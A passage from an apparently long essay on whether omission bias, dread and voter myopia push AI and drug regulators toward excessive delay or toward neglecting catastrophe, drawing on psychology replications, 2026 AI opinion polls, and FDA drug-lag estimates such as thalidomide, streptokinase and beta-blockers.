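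Connolly and Reb (2003), in *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, argue that the vaccination studies do not show a general reluctance to vaccinate. They gave 103 students and 192 other adults a choice in which the risks from the disease and the vaccine were balanced. Someone who prefers inaction should refuse the vaccine, but a clear majority of each group accepted it.

Connolly and Reb blame the earlier results partly on how researchers measured reluctance. Participants in the original task considered vaccine death rates from 0 to 10 per 10,000, as Jiménez, Mesoudi and Tehrani explain in *No evidence that omission and confirmation biases affect the perception and recall*. Connolly and Reb think the task demands trade-offs too complex for most people. The scale also stops at the break-even point, so a participant who misunderstands the question or answers carelessly can err only toward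 reluctance.

Gupta, Watanabe and Laurent (2021) also found little reluctance to vaccinate in *Psychological predictors of vaccination intentions among U.S. undergraduates and online panel workers*. They told 308 students that health authorities recommended a vaccine against a fictitious childhood disease, and that 12% of vaccinations led to adverse events. About 62% said they would definitely vaccinate an imaginary infant, and only 1.3% said they definitely would not. But the students did not have to compare a death rate from the vaccine with one from the disease, and the official recommendation may have swayed them.

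Connolly and Reb argue that people choose the option they expect to regret less if things go badly. Anticipated regret led some of their participants to favour vaccination and others to oppose it, and few mentioned action or inaction when explaining their choices. Regret could still push a regulator towards delay, because people rarely regret deaths they never hear about.

Baron and Ritov replied in *Omission bias, individual differences, and normality* (2004) with new data, collected using methods they considered appropriate. They still found omission bias, but some participants had the opposite bias, towards action. They argue that omission bias is worth worrying about even if only a substantial minority of people have it. A bias limited to a minority is consistent with Connolly and Reb's finding that most people choose the vaccine. That minority could delay a decision on a committee that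 needs broad agreement, but its existence doesn't show that a typical official is biased.

Baron and Ritov also concluded that the bias depends less on whether someone acts than on whether they cause the harm directly. *Perceived morality of direct versus indirect harm* (Ziano, Wang and colleagues, 2021) repeated a test of this idea. In one story, an administrator wants to stop a former alcoholic from getting the next available liver. He can lower that patient's priority score by 20 points or raise everyone else's by 20. Both are acts with the same result, but participants tended to judge lowering the patient's score to be more wrong. Across the stories, the preference for indirect harm was a little under 0.5 standard deviations, compared with 0.7 in the original experiment.

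If people judge harm more leniently when it is caused indirectly, a regulator would get some leniency for either mistake. Patients die of their disease when he delays a good drug and from a company's product when he approves a bad one.

### Replications of the moral judgements

The evidence on how people judge acts and omissions has held up better than the evidence for the identifiable victim effect. Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020), in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, repeated the tennis and accident stories with 313 Americans recruited online, after publicly registering their plan. Each participant read only one ending of each story, so nobody could compare John's silence with his recommendation. Participants still rated harmful acts as more immoral than harmful omissions, by 0.45 to 0.47 of a standard deviation, and held the person who acted more responsible, by 0.40 to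 0.53. FORRT's online catalogue, which also covers the Rokia experiment, lists no other replication of Spranca's study in its entry *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*.

Participants who saw only one ending also tended to think that John intended the harm more when he acted, so part of the gap may reflect a reasonable guess about his motives. Jamison and colleagues also expected people to associate action with more regret, but their participants associated slightly more regret with inaction. In an earlier experiment by Baron and Ritov, about two-thirds of 62 students thought that an investor who missed a larger profit by keeping his shares would feel better than one who missed it by switching. Regret evidently depends on the situation and can't fully explain omission bias.

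*Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2022), a meta-analysis by Yeung, Yay and Feldman, pooled 21 samples and again found an average effect of 0.45 of a standard deviation, with a margin of error from 0.14 to 0.77. An earlier version of the analysis, Yeung's *Omission-Commission Asymmetries in Morality*, put the average at 0.80, also from 21 samples, so the estimate depends heavily on how researchers analyse the data. The meta-analysis found some sign of publication bias, though the effect remained after most corrections for it. Feldman also worked on the replications that failed to find an identifiable victim effect, so a general tendency of his group to get null results can't explain those failures.

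The meta-analysis found stronger effects for morality and blame than for decisions. Omission bias may therefore describe the legislators who question an official better than it describes the official. He could still delay a drug because he expects them to blame him more for a harmful approval than for a harmful delay. *The omission strategy* argues that the way people condemn each other's acts and omissions can explain why they choose omissions. American law gave drug companies a similar incentive. Baron and Ritov noted in 1994 that a company was liable for harm from a well-made, compulsory vaccine, but not for harm from failing to produce one.

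Jiménez and colleagues also looked for the bias in how people perceive and remember injuries. They asked 202 women to imagine that their one-year-old had various symptoms, caused either by a vaccine or by the disease it prevents. The cause had no detectable effect on how severe the women thought the symptoms were or how well they remembered them. In an earlier study that Jiménez and colleagues describe, people tended to put 9 of 13 symptoms in a milder category when a disease rather than a vaccine caused them, so the evidence on severity is mixed. Neither result contradicts Spranca and colleagues, because people can think two injuries are equally bad and still blame someone more for one of them.

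### People in an official's place

Few experiments ask people to decide as a regulator would, and the closest concern medicine rather than AI or driverless cars. In another experiment by Spranca and colleagues, 48 students considered an infection with a 20% chance of causing permanent brain damage. A treatment would prevent that damage but had a 15% chance of causing the same damage. The students rated treating and doing nothing on a scale from −100 to 100, imagining themselves as a physician, a patient and a public health official in turn. They then did the same with the risks swapped.

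| Ratings in the role of public health official | Doing nothing | Treating |
|---|---|---|
| Treating is safer (15% risk against 20%) | −38 | 46 |
| Doing nothing is safer (15% risk against 20%) | 62 | −68 |

The safer option scored 62 when it meant doing nothing but 46 when it meant treating. The more dangerous option also scored better when it meant doing nothing. On average, the students marked action down by 23 points as officials, 14 as patients and 11 as physicians, though the differences between roles could be due to chance. This penalty seldom changed which option they preferred. Across the three roles, they rated the more harmful inaction above the less harmful treatment in only 13% of comparisons, and made the opposite mistake, preferring a more harmful treatment, in 2%.

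Zikmund-Fisher, Sarr and colleagues (2006), in *A matter of perspective*, asked 2,399 people to imagine themselves in one of four roles and make decisions about a vaccine for a deadly flu and chemotherapy for a slow-growing cancer. According to Scientific American, the flu had a 10% chance of causing death and the vaccine a 5% chance.

| Role | Chose the vaccine | Chose chemotherapy |
|---|---|---|
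| Patient deciding for themselves | 48% | 60% |
| Parent deciding for a child | 57% | 72% |
| Physician treating one patient | 73% | 68% |
| Medical director writing guidelines | 63% | 68% |

The medical directors, whose role is closest to a regulator's, chose the safer option more often than the patients did, so taking responsibility for other people seems to weaken omission bias. But more than a third of the directors still turned down a vaccine that would have halved the risk of death.

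Real regulators also have to answer for their decisions. Tetlock and Boettger (1994), in *Accountability amplifies the status quo effect when change creates victims*, asked people to judge whether a drug was acceptable for the US market. Participants were especially unwilling to accept risk when the drug was not yet on sale and when they felt accountable for their decisions. If a drug that was not yet on sale carried a moderate or high risk, accountable participants were especially likely to put off the decision or pass it to someone else, even though the drug would save many more people than it would kill.

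This is the best experimental support for the critics' claim that fear of blame leads to delay. Tetlock and Boettger attribute the result to both blame avoidance and loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. They also warn that a choice that looks irrational in one ethical or political framework may look reasonable in another. An official in a democracy may think he ought to be more careful when he has to answer to the public.

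People in this experiment tolerated less risk from a drug that was not yet on sale than from one already on sale. If they treat software the same way, they will tolerate less risk from a new AI system than from one that millions already use.

### When halting is the act

Holding back a new drug looks like inaction because the drug needs a licence. Most AI products do not need one, so blocking them looks like action.

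People can easily confuse omission bias with a preference for the status quo, because leaving things as they are usually requires no action. Xiao, Lam and colleagues describe William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser's 1988 experiments, which first demonstrated status quo bias. Some participants chose among options presented neutrally, while others saw one of the same options described as the existing arrangement. If that description makes the option more popular, people are favouring the status quo.

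In *Status-quo and omission biases*, Ritov and Baron separated the preference for inaction from the preference for the status quo by using stories in which something would change unless somebody acted. Participants preferred inaction even when it led to change. When both options required action, Ritov and Baron found no preference for the status quo. Schweitzer did find one in such cases, and Baron and Ritov's 1994 experiments also found a separate preference for the status quo. So people probably have both biases, which can favor opposite choices.

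AI development that is already under way resembles Ritov and Baron's stories, because more capable systems will probably arrive unless someone intervenes.

| Decision | If officials do nothing | Omission bias favours | Status quo bias favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new drug is waiting for a licence | The drug stays off the market | Delay | Delay |
| Doctors suspect that a drug on sale is harmful | The drug stays on sale | Leaving it on sale | Leaving it on sale |
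| A finished AI model needs a licence | The model stays unreleased | Delay | Delay |
| Companies are developing more powerful AI and need no licence | Development continues | Letting it continue | Either, depending on what people regard as the status quo |

In the last case, both sides can claim to be defending the status quo. A company may see that as the freedom to build larger models, while an advocate of caution may see it as a world without superintelligence. Omission bias favours the company, because halting development requires a government to act.

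The same bias can therefore lead to opposite mistakes. A parent who will accept a vaccine risk of at most 5 in 10,000 to avoid a disease risk of 10 in 10,000 counts a death from inaction as half a death from action. Suppose an official weighs deaths that way, and that stopping an AI system would delay cures and lead to 1,000 deaths. If the system needs a licence, he will refuse it whenever the system would kill more than 500 people. If the system can run without a licence unless he orders a halt, he will order one only when the system would kill more than 2,000. So he wrongly blocks a system that would kill 700 people if the law requires a licence, and wrongly permits one that would kill 1,500 if it doesn't.

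People may even oppose a halt that they think would do good. In *Norms against voting for coerced reform*, Baron and Jurney asked participants about prohibitions and binding agreements, and some refused to support reforms that they thought would improve matters. They objected that a reform would harm some group, take away a choice people ought to have, or distribute its burdens and benefits unfairly. A binding pause on AI would invite all of these objections, with patients waiting for cures as an obvious example of a harmed group. Some of these objections may be morally sound, but they are still evidence against the idea that public opinion naturally favours caution.

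Whether a choice counts as an omission also depends on who makes it. For a company, releasing a model is an act and holding it back is an omission, but for a legislature with no licensing law, banning the release is the act. If a released model causes a disaster, people may blame the company much more than the legislators who allowed it. Their judgments may also depend on what they regard as normal conduct, as Prentice and Koehler suggest in *A Normality Bias in Legal Decision Making*. Long trials are normal for drug companies, while software firms normally release products quickly. But Baron and Ritov found only a small normality bias, which could not account for omission bias.

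A good way to test for omission bias in AI policy would be to ask pairs of questions in which inaction leads to opposite outcomes. *OMIT the Action* (2026), a benchmark that measures the bias in AI models rather than people, uses this method. In one version of a story, the decision-maker can euthanise a deer. In the other, a friend will euthanise it unless the decision-maker steps in. Someone who recommends inaction both times lets the deer live in one version and die in the other, so they must prefer inaction itself. An experimenter could ask people whether they would license a particular AI system, and whether they would halt its release if it needed no licence, giving the same forecast of deaths each time. Anyone who said no to both would be choosing the default regardless of the forecast.

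Lawmakers can choose what happens if officials do nothing. A pause on training AI models could end after six months unless officials renew it, or continue until they lift it. A law could instead require officials, after six months, to sign either a renewal or a permission to resume, and to give reasons. Status quo bias might still influence them, but neither choice would count as doing nothing.

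## Is catastrophe really the more visible danger?

Critics of AI regulation usually assume that disasters get more public attention than slow losses. Nieman Reports' *Understanding Factors of Risk Perception* notes that people fear plane crashes, which kill many passengers in one place, more than heart disease, which kills hundreds of thousands more people one at a time. If the same pattern holds for AI, officials will hear far more about a possible catastrophe than about patients waiting for a cure. Advocates of caution suspect the reverse, because people find it hard to take a disaster seriously when it has never happened.

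### Fear and judged risk

*How safe is safe enough?* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) introduced the method behind much of the evidence for the critics' assumption. The study's 76 participants, members of the Oregon League of Women Voters and their husbands, considered 30 activities and technologies, from skiing to nuclear power. They judged how risky or how beneficial each one was and how much safer it ought to be. They also rated it on nine scales, such as whether it kills people one at a time or many at once.

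The nine scales mainly measured two things, dread risk and unknown risk. Dread risk is high for hazards that are likely to be fatal, can kill many people at once and arouse gut fear. Unknown risk is high for hazards that are new, poorly understood and slow to take effect. The more people dreaded an activity, the riskier they tended to judge it (a correlation of 0.64), and the riskier it seemed, the more they wanted the risk reduced. *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, describes related work in which people also rated how strictly they wanted governments to regulate each hazard. People tended to want stricter rules for the hazards they dreaded more.

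The legal scholar Cass Sunstein adds that strong emotion makes people focus on how bad an outcome would be and hardly consider how likely it is. Someone in that state would fear an AI catastrophe about as much at odds of one in 100,000 as at one in 100.

*What makes risk acceptable?* (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016) repeated the 1978 study with 75 Americans recruited online. Participants ranked the 30 risks in nearly the same order as in the original study (correlation 0.83), and dread and the unknown again accounted for most of the differences between hazards. But some average ratings fit badly with the idea that people think catastrophes are the greatest danger. For the scores in the last column, each participant gave the least risky activity a 10 and scored the others in proportion.

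| Activity | Kills many at once (1–7) | Dread (1–7) | Judged risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial aviation | 6.0 | 4.5 | 34 |
| Nuclear power | 6.0 | 5.3 | 64 |
| Handguns | 4.0 | 4.4 | 77 |
| Motor vehicles | 4.1 | 2.6 | 50 |
| Smoking | 2.4 | 2.7 | 56 |

Participants dreaded flying much more than smoking but judged smoking to be riskier. People can apparently fear one thing more and still recognise that another kills more often.

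The critics' argument depends on fear affecting what people want governments to do, and the replication supports this less strongly than the original study did. In 1978 the correlation between how risky an activity seemed and how much safer people wanted it to be was 0.66 among participants who had first judged risks and 0.75 among those who had first judged benefits. In the replication these figures were 0.19 and 0.25, too small to distinguish from zero. On average, its participants accepted the present risk of handguns, which they had placed at the top of the list, and would have let flying become slightly more dangerous. They also wanted skiing to be at least seven times safer, an odd result that suggests some of them misunderstood the question.

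Sokołowska-Pohorille and Rey (2025), in *The taxonomy of risky activities and technologies*, repeated the study with 382 people and added newer concerns, such as fake news on the internet. The two dimensions again described the average ratings well but fitted individuals' ratings only modestly. We may therefore learn little from the averages about how a particular legislator thinks.

It isn't obvious where AI would fall in these ratings. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) describes AI as a typical example of a hazard that is new and seems hard to control. In Fox-Glassman and Weber's data, lack of control is part of the dread dimension, which is associated with higher judged risk. But hazards that scored high on the unknown dimension tended to be judged less risky than familiar ones.

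### Disasters nobody has lived through

Most of those 30 activities had injured or killed people for decades, but nobody has lived through an AI catastrophe. Ralph Hertwig and colleagues reported in 2004 that people who learn odds from experience rather than from a written description tend to give rare events too little weight.

Part of this is simple arithmetic. If a disaster has a 1% chance of happening in any year, there is an 82% chance that it won't happen in 20 years, and people who judge by experience will then see no danger. If it happens once in that time, they will put the annual risk at 5%, which is five times too high. Sunstein's account fits people who already have a frightening outcome in mind, while Hertwig's fits people who have seen nothing go wrong.

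Experience can never correct people who underestimate the risk of extinction, because anyone who looks back at the past will find that humanity survived it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who has long warned of this danger, argues in a chapter on biases in judging global risks that people give extinction too little weight for reasons like this.

In an American survey published in January 2019, respondents put the chance of a serious spread of infectious disease at 50% on average. GovAI's *Appendix C*, which lists the results for 15 global risks, places it twelfth for likelihood, below water crises, mass migration and the failure of global governance, and seventh for impact. Harmful consequences of AI tied for last place in likelihood, at 45%, and had the second-lowest score for impact. Covid-19 began to spread at the end of 2019. One pandemic doesn't prove that 50% was too low, but it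 shows that a low place on the public's list is poor evidence that a danger is remote.

The first disaster of any kind is hypothetical until it happens, but some commentators treat the lack of a precedent as a reason to stop discussing the danger. *Big bang, low bar* criticises a 2023 Nature editorial calling for an end to talk of AI doomsday while AI poses risks today, and a Washington Post article describing extinction by AI as a purely hypothetical risk.

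Nuclear power complicates the idea that people need a precedent before they fear a technology. In a 1978 study, a year before the accident at Three Mile Island and eight years before Chernobyl, participants rated it at about 6.4 out of 7 for its power to kill many people at once. It also stood out from the other technologies for how much people dreaded it and how unknown its risks seemed. But most people had already seen pictures of Hiroshima. People may dread a technology before its first major accident if they associate it with destruction they have seen elsewhere.

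### Voters who pay for relief but not for prevention

People can fear a danger without being willing to pay to prevent it. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared data on American natural disasters and government spending with election returns. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparedness. They estimate that $1 spent on preparedness prevents about $15 of future damage, so politicians who spent only where voters rewarded it were passing up a very good investment.

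Federal budgets followed the same pattern. According to Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021), 3% of federal disaster spending between 1985 and 2010 went to preparedness and 97% to relief. At a return of 15 to one, moving $1 billion from relief to preparedness would prevent $15 billion of damage, though the average return would presumably fall as the best projects ran out.

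This is the best evidence that democracies can neglect catastrophes, because it concerns real votes and budgets. It fits the symmetry argument because AI safety work is also a form of preparedness, and voters may not reward it either.

The comparison has limits. A flood wall costs money but doesn't keep medicine from anyone, so voters who ignore flood walls might still notice a rule that visibly holds back a treatment. Floods and hurricanes also leave survivors whom a government can help afterwards, which gives voters some reason to wait. Extinction would leave nobody to help, and a voter who understood that might demand prevention.

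Disaster research also casts doubt on the idea that one frightening event would be enough to build support for prevention. In a study described by Route Fifty, people who had lived with wildfires or hurricanes were no more willing to pay for preparedness than people who had not. The study suggests that people oppose this spending mainly because they don't know how much better preparedness works than relief. A disaster may even lead people to expect relief from governments rather than preparedness, because relief is what they see.

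### What the public says about AI

Polls show clearly that most Americans want AI to develop more slowly, but not that they are thinking about catastrophe. In late September 2026, the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, polled 2,140 adults. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, while only 8% thought it was developing too slowly.

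Other polls gave similar results. In a February poll by Pew Research Center, 63% said AI was advancing too quickly and 2% said too slowly (*Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026). In a May poll by YouGov (2026), the figures were 71% and 2%. Wording probably explains some of the difference, since Pew let people say they were not sure, and 16% did.

Few people say AI is moving too slowly. They may be overlooking the patients who die waiting, or they may have considered those patients and still think AI is too dangerous. The reasons people give are better evidence of which victims they notice. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that about eight in ten wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a high priority, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Only about half said so about promoting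 innovation. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, said his main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He also mentioned the film "Terminator", in which robots "came back and killed everybody." The film may give people a picture of an AI disaster that has not occurred, as Hiroshima did for nuclear power.

Americans seem lukewarm in their hopes for medical progress from AI. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in March 2026 they were divided about AI's effect on health care, though more of them expected harm than good in education and in their daily lives. Health is therefore one of AI's better-regarded uses, but these results hardly suggest that the public is impatient for cures.

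Many people agree that extreme dangers matter when pollsters ask about them directly. According to Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, 59% of Americans agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Some of those who disagreed said that other problems were more urgent or that AI was not yet a threat, as one would expect of a danger without a precedent. However, respondents could agree with the statement without saying what they would give up to reduce the risk.

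Questions written by campaigners can also make the public sound more alarmed. Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* reports that two-thirds of adults think advanced AI is likely to cause significant harm to humanity if companies develop it without proper safeguards. The institute campaigns for tighter control of AI, and specifying that proper safeguards are missing encourages a worried answer.

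### Catastrophe stories and cure stories

Polls can't show whether frightening stories about AI make people worry. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested this with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI wiping out humanity, about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, while a control group read none.

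In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, headlines about extinction raised people's rating of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 points in the third. When participants in the third experiment used a ten-point scale, the rise was 0.31 points, which was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. So catastrophe stories do increase people's concern, but only slightly. In every group, people thought both present harms and benefits more likely than catastrophe. This contradicts the idea that the public is too preoccupied with catastrophe to notice anything else, at least in 2024, when the experiments took place.

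Participants also rated the impact of a catastrophe, if one occurred, about as high as the impact of AI's present harms. A ten-point scale leaves little room to show that one outcome is a million times worse than another, and other research suggests that people's concern also grows much more slowly than the number of victims. In Kogut and Ritov's study, for example, students who read no personal details about the children promised about as much money for one sick child as for eight.

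Suppose that concern rises by one unit whenever the number of deaths grows tenfold. A thousand deaths then cause 3 units of concern, a million cause 6, and eight billion cause just under 10. Extinction would seem less than twice as bad as a million deaths, although it would kill 8,000 times as many people. This kind of insensitivity makes people underrate whichever outcome kills more. They underrate extinction when they compare it with a delay that causes a million deaths, and they underrate that same delay when they compare it with an AI accident that kills a thousand.

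Longer and more personal appeals may have larger effects. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed people at a Harvard talk before and after Soares argued that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. Among the 89 who answered both times, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from about 50% to about 70%. The median exaggerates the change because people chose from seven broad ranges. The mean rose by only six percentage points, and 61% of participants did not change their answer. Newcomers changed their estimates most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it.

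We can't infer public opinion from these estimates, because the respondents had chosen to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Soares, who gave the talk, also helped write up the results. In a 2023 survey that Kestin and Soares cite, AI researchers gave a median answer of 5% to a similar question.

Some campaigners have concluded that warning of extinction is a poor way to win support. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that people avoid thinking about their own deaths, misjudge exponential growth and can't connect extinction with their own lives. They tested messages on 1,063 people and recommend talking about nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. They were looking for messages that mobilise people, not testing whether people judge the risk correctly. Still, campaigners would have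 less reason to switch to other harms if extinction held the public's attention as much as critics of AI regulation suppose.

Frightening stories might also hide the victims of delay less directly, by making AI seem less beneficial. In *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022) repeated an experiment on the affect heuristic, the habit of judging something's risks and benefits from one overall feeling about it. People who learned that a technology was risky also thought it less beneficial, and those who learned that it was beneficial thought it less risky. Sokołowska-Pohorille and Rey likewise found that individuals who saw a hazard as riskier tended strongly to see it as less useful.

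If people judge AI the same way, a story about extinction could make them doubt that AI will cure anything, and so lower their estimate of how many patients a delay would kill. A story about cures could make a catastrophe seem less likely. Neither inference is sound, because an AI able to find new medicines may also be capable enough to be dangerous.

Neither these experiments nor the polls made people choose between lives lost to delay and lives lost to disaster. A Fox News poll came closest, asking voters to choose between developing AI carefully to manage the risks and developing it rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten chose caution, but the result might have been different if the reason for speed had been to help a sick relative. A direct test would tell people how many patients a delay would probably kill and how many deaths from disaster it would probably prevent,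 then vary the two numbers separately. People who would accept 1,000 deaths from delay only if it prevented 2,000 deaths from disaster would be giving extra weight to the patients, while those who would accept them to prevent 500 would be giving extra weight to the victims of the disaster.

### Before and after the first disaster

The critics' assumption is most plausible after a disaster, or when people have a vivid substitute for one. Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) argue in *The Social Amplification of Risk* that events experts consider minor sometimes cause great public alarm because news coverage, institutions and culture can amplify or dampen people's response to a hazard. An AI accident that killed a few dozen people could therefore change opinion more than years of warnings about extinction.

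The alarm might not lead to the right precautions. If the accident involved a power grid, legislators would probably write rules for AI in power grids, and those rules might do nothing about models that help people design pathogens. Legislators might also go from neglecting one group of victims to neglecting the other. Suppose that before any accident they notice one in ten of the deaths a rule would prevent and half of those it would cause through delay. They would reject a rule that prevents 1,000 deaths and causes 600, because they would see 100 deaths prevented and 300 caused. After an accident, they might notice every death a rule would prevent but only one in ten of those from delay. They would adopt a rule that prevents 100 deaths and causes 600, because they would see 100 deaths prevented and 60 caused.

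## What drug regulation shows about deaths from delay

Drug approval offers evidence that surveys and experiments can't provide about how many people die while a regulator deliberates. The FDA has reviewed new drugs since 1938, and economists have argued for half a century about how many patients its caution has killed.

### Thalidomide and the 1962 law

Under the 1938 law, a company could sell a new drug unless the FDA objected within a set period, at first sixty days. In 1960 the drug company Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. The application went to Frances Kelsey, who had just joined a staff of seven full-time and four part-time reviewers. According to WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026), she twice found that Merrell's evidence did not prove the drug safe, though she did not necessarily think it was unsafe. She had still not approved it in 1961,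 when news came from Europe that thalidomide caused severe birth defects.

About 10,000 children worldwide were born with such defects. Gieringer (1985) estimates in *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval* that approving the drug in the United States would have added between 10,000 and 19,000 more. Without approval, the country had 17 cases, according to the FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations*. People saved by a justified delay usually never find out, but in this case Americans could see from Europe what they had escaped.

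Gieringer thinks the FDA was also lucky. 13 of 22 later animal experiments failed to reveal the danger, so more laboratory tests might well have led Kelsey to approve the drug. The delay worked because other countries had already allowed the drug, and injuries there showed that it was dangerous.

In October 1962 Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris amendments. Companies now had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and they needed the FDA's permission to test it on people. They could no longer sell a drug just because the agency had not objected in time. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Deadly Overcaution* points out that the problem with thalidomide was its safety, and that the old law had kept it off the market. Between 1962 and 1967 the average review time rose from seven months to thirty.

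### Fewer drugs, and later ones

In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure what the amendments had cost. He used earlier trends in the drug market to project how many new drugs companies would have introduced without them, and concluded that the law had cut the number from 41 a year to 16. He estimated the cost to consumers at $350 million to $450 million and the benefit at $100 million.

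Gieringer, who shares Peltzman's low opinion of the FDA, describes several weaknesses in this estimate. The decline began some months before the amendments took effect, and a similar decline occurred in other countries. Drug companies may have become more careful on their own after thalidomide. Peltzman also measured the value of drugs by what people spent on them, but worthless patent medicines have often sold well.

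Comparing two countries avoids some of these problems, because a shortage of easy discoveries would have affected Britain too. According to *Deadly Overcaution*, companies introduced 204 new drugs in the United States between 1977 and 1987, and 114 of them had already been on sale in Britain, for more than five years on average. Of the 186 drugs introduced in Britain, only 41 were already on sale in the United States. Critics call this gap the "drug lag". The two countries later withdrew drugs for safety reasons at similar rates, so Americans seem to have gained little protection by waiting.

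That is good evidence of delay, but it doesn't show how many people died. The Petrie-Flom Center's *Serious risks from new prescription drugs* (2014) reports that independent reviewers judged only 8% of 946 new products from one decade clinically superior to existing treatments, and two to be breakthroughs. If most new drugs add so little, a long delay to a typical one kills very few people, and most deaths from delay come from the late arrival of a few drugs.

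### How critics count the dead

The usual method multiplies the number of lives a drug saves each year by the length of the delay. Gieringer applies it to all new drugs together, which he credits with lowering the American death rate by 50 to 102 per 100,000 from 1950 to 1977, or roughly two to four per 100,000 each year. If every drug had arrived a year later, the death rate would have been roughly two to four per 100,000 higher each year, causing 37,000 to 76,000 extra deaths per decade. He admits that his estimates of the drugs' contribution are partly guesses, based on death statistics and conversations with medical experts.

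*Deadly Overcaution* gives a simpler example. American hospitals were treating about 700,000 heart attack patients a year, and 9% of them died there. Streptokinase, a drug that dissolves blood clots, reduced such deaths by 18%, so it could have saved about 11,000 people a year. The FDA took two years to approve this use, which implies about 22,000 deaths from the delay.

This assumes that every patient would have received the drug and that the FDA needed no time to review the application. If we count only the six months between the FDA's advisers recommending approval and the agency granting it, the toll falls to about 5,500. Discussing another drug, *Deadly Overcaution* argues that a slow start makes no difference, since the drug would have reached its eventual level of use sooner without the review. That is right, but the calculation must then use the level of use the drug actually reaches.

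The most famous estimates of deaths from drug delay concern beta-blockers. In November 1981 the FDA approved one of them, timolol, for preventing second heart attacks. A study published seven months earlier had suggested that it could save between 6,500 and 10,000 Americans a year, so Gieringer attributes 4,000 to 5,800 deaths to the seven-month delay. When he counts from 1974, when clinical evidence for such drugs first appeared, he gets 45,000 to 70,000. The second figure is about twelve times the first only because he starts counting earlier. Accepting it means believing that the FDA should have acted on the evidence available in 1974, without the later study.

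Econlib's encyclopedia entry on the subject reports that Europeans got beta-blockers in 1967 and Americans in 1976, and that the drugs were then estimated to save at least 10,000 lives a year. But Gieringer notes that the FDA had approved the beta-blocker propranolol in 1968. American doctors could legally have prescribed it to patients after a heart attack, though many were reluctant to prescribe a drug for an unapproved use.

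In 1978 William Wardell, a leading critic of the drug lag, applied the figure of 10,000 lives a year to another beta-blocker, practolol. Its tablets had left the British market two years earlier, according to Hansard (1978), the record of debates in Parliament. By November 1977 British regulators had received about 1,620 reports of suspected reactions, including 25 deaths, although the minister who gave Parliament these figures warned that practolol might not have caused all of them. Abraham and Davis (2006), in *Testing times*, call it the first British drug disaster after thalidomide and blame a culture of reluctant regulation that trusted the industry. That trust may explain some of Britain's lead in the drug lag studies.

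Wardell knew about the side effects and thought doctors could now keep them small. Even if practolol caused all 25 deaths, saving 10,000 lives a year would far outweigh them. However, in a large trial of the drug, nearly all of the fall in deaths was among patients whose heart attack had damaged the front of the heart, so an estimate of deaths from delay that assumed every heart attack patient would benefit would be much too high.

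Doctors also take time to adopt a drug after regulators approve it. Nineteen years after the timolol decision, UCSF's *Wider use of beta-blockers after heart attacks could save thousands of lives* (2000) still called for doctors to prescribe beta-blockers to more patients. But the same drugs may have killed patients having surgery. Hawkes (2013), in *Use of β blockers during surgery may have caused 10 000 deaths*, describes an analysis of a guideline that recommended them for these patients. The guideline relied heavily on a trial led by a researcher whose work other scientists have since discredited, and following it may have caused up to 10,000 deaths in Britain. A critic who had trusted that trial would have counted many of the patients who died among those the drugs saved.

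Gieringer concludes that delays have killed far more people than drug disasters have. But he compares an estimate of all deaths from delay with a count of deaths from disasters that people noticed, such as an asthma inhaler that killed about 3,500 children in the 1960s. That count would leave out deaths from a drug that slightly raised the rate of heart attacks among millions of users.

### Choosing the standard of proof by disease

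In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) ask how strong trial evidence should be before a regulator approves a drug. In an earlier version, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) work out the answer for 25 leading causes of death in the United States.

In their model, half the patients in a trial take the new drug and half take a placebo or the existing treatment. The regulator approves the drug if the first group does better by more than some threshold. By custom, the regulator sets the threshold so that a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of passing by luck. Lowering the threshold leads to fewer wrong delays but more wrong approvals. A larger trial reduces both errors but makes every patient who needs the drug wait longer.

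Let α be the chance that a useless drug passes and β the chance that an effective one fails. Let N be the number of people with the disease, c₁ the harm that a useless drug's side effects do to each of them, and c₂ the harm each suffers if an effective drug never arrives. Montazerhodjat and Lo assume that the drug is as likely to work as not. The expected harm from a wrong decision is then

½ × N × (α × c₁ + β × c₂).

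They add the harm done during the trial, both to participants who take a useless drug and to everyone who waits longer for an effective one. Then they search for the trial size and threshold that minimize the total.

Montazerhodjat and Lo base the two harms on national health statistics and score them from 0 for full health to 1 for death. They use 0.07 for side effects, whatever the disease. To score the harm of a disease, they add the deaths it causes in a year to the years of healthy life that living patients lose to disability, then divide by the number of people who have the disease or died of it. Pancreatic cancer scores 0.71 and prostate cancer 0.05.

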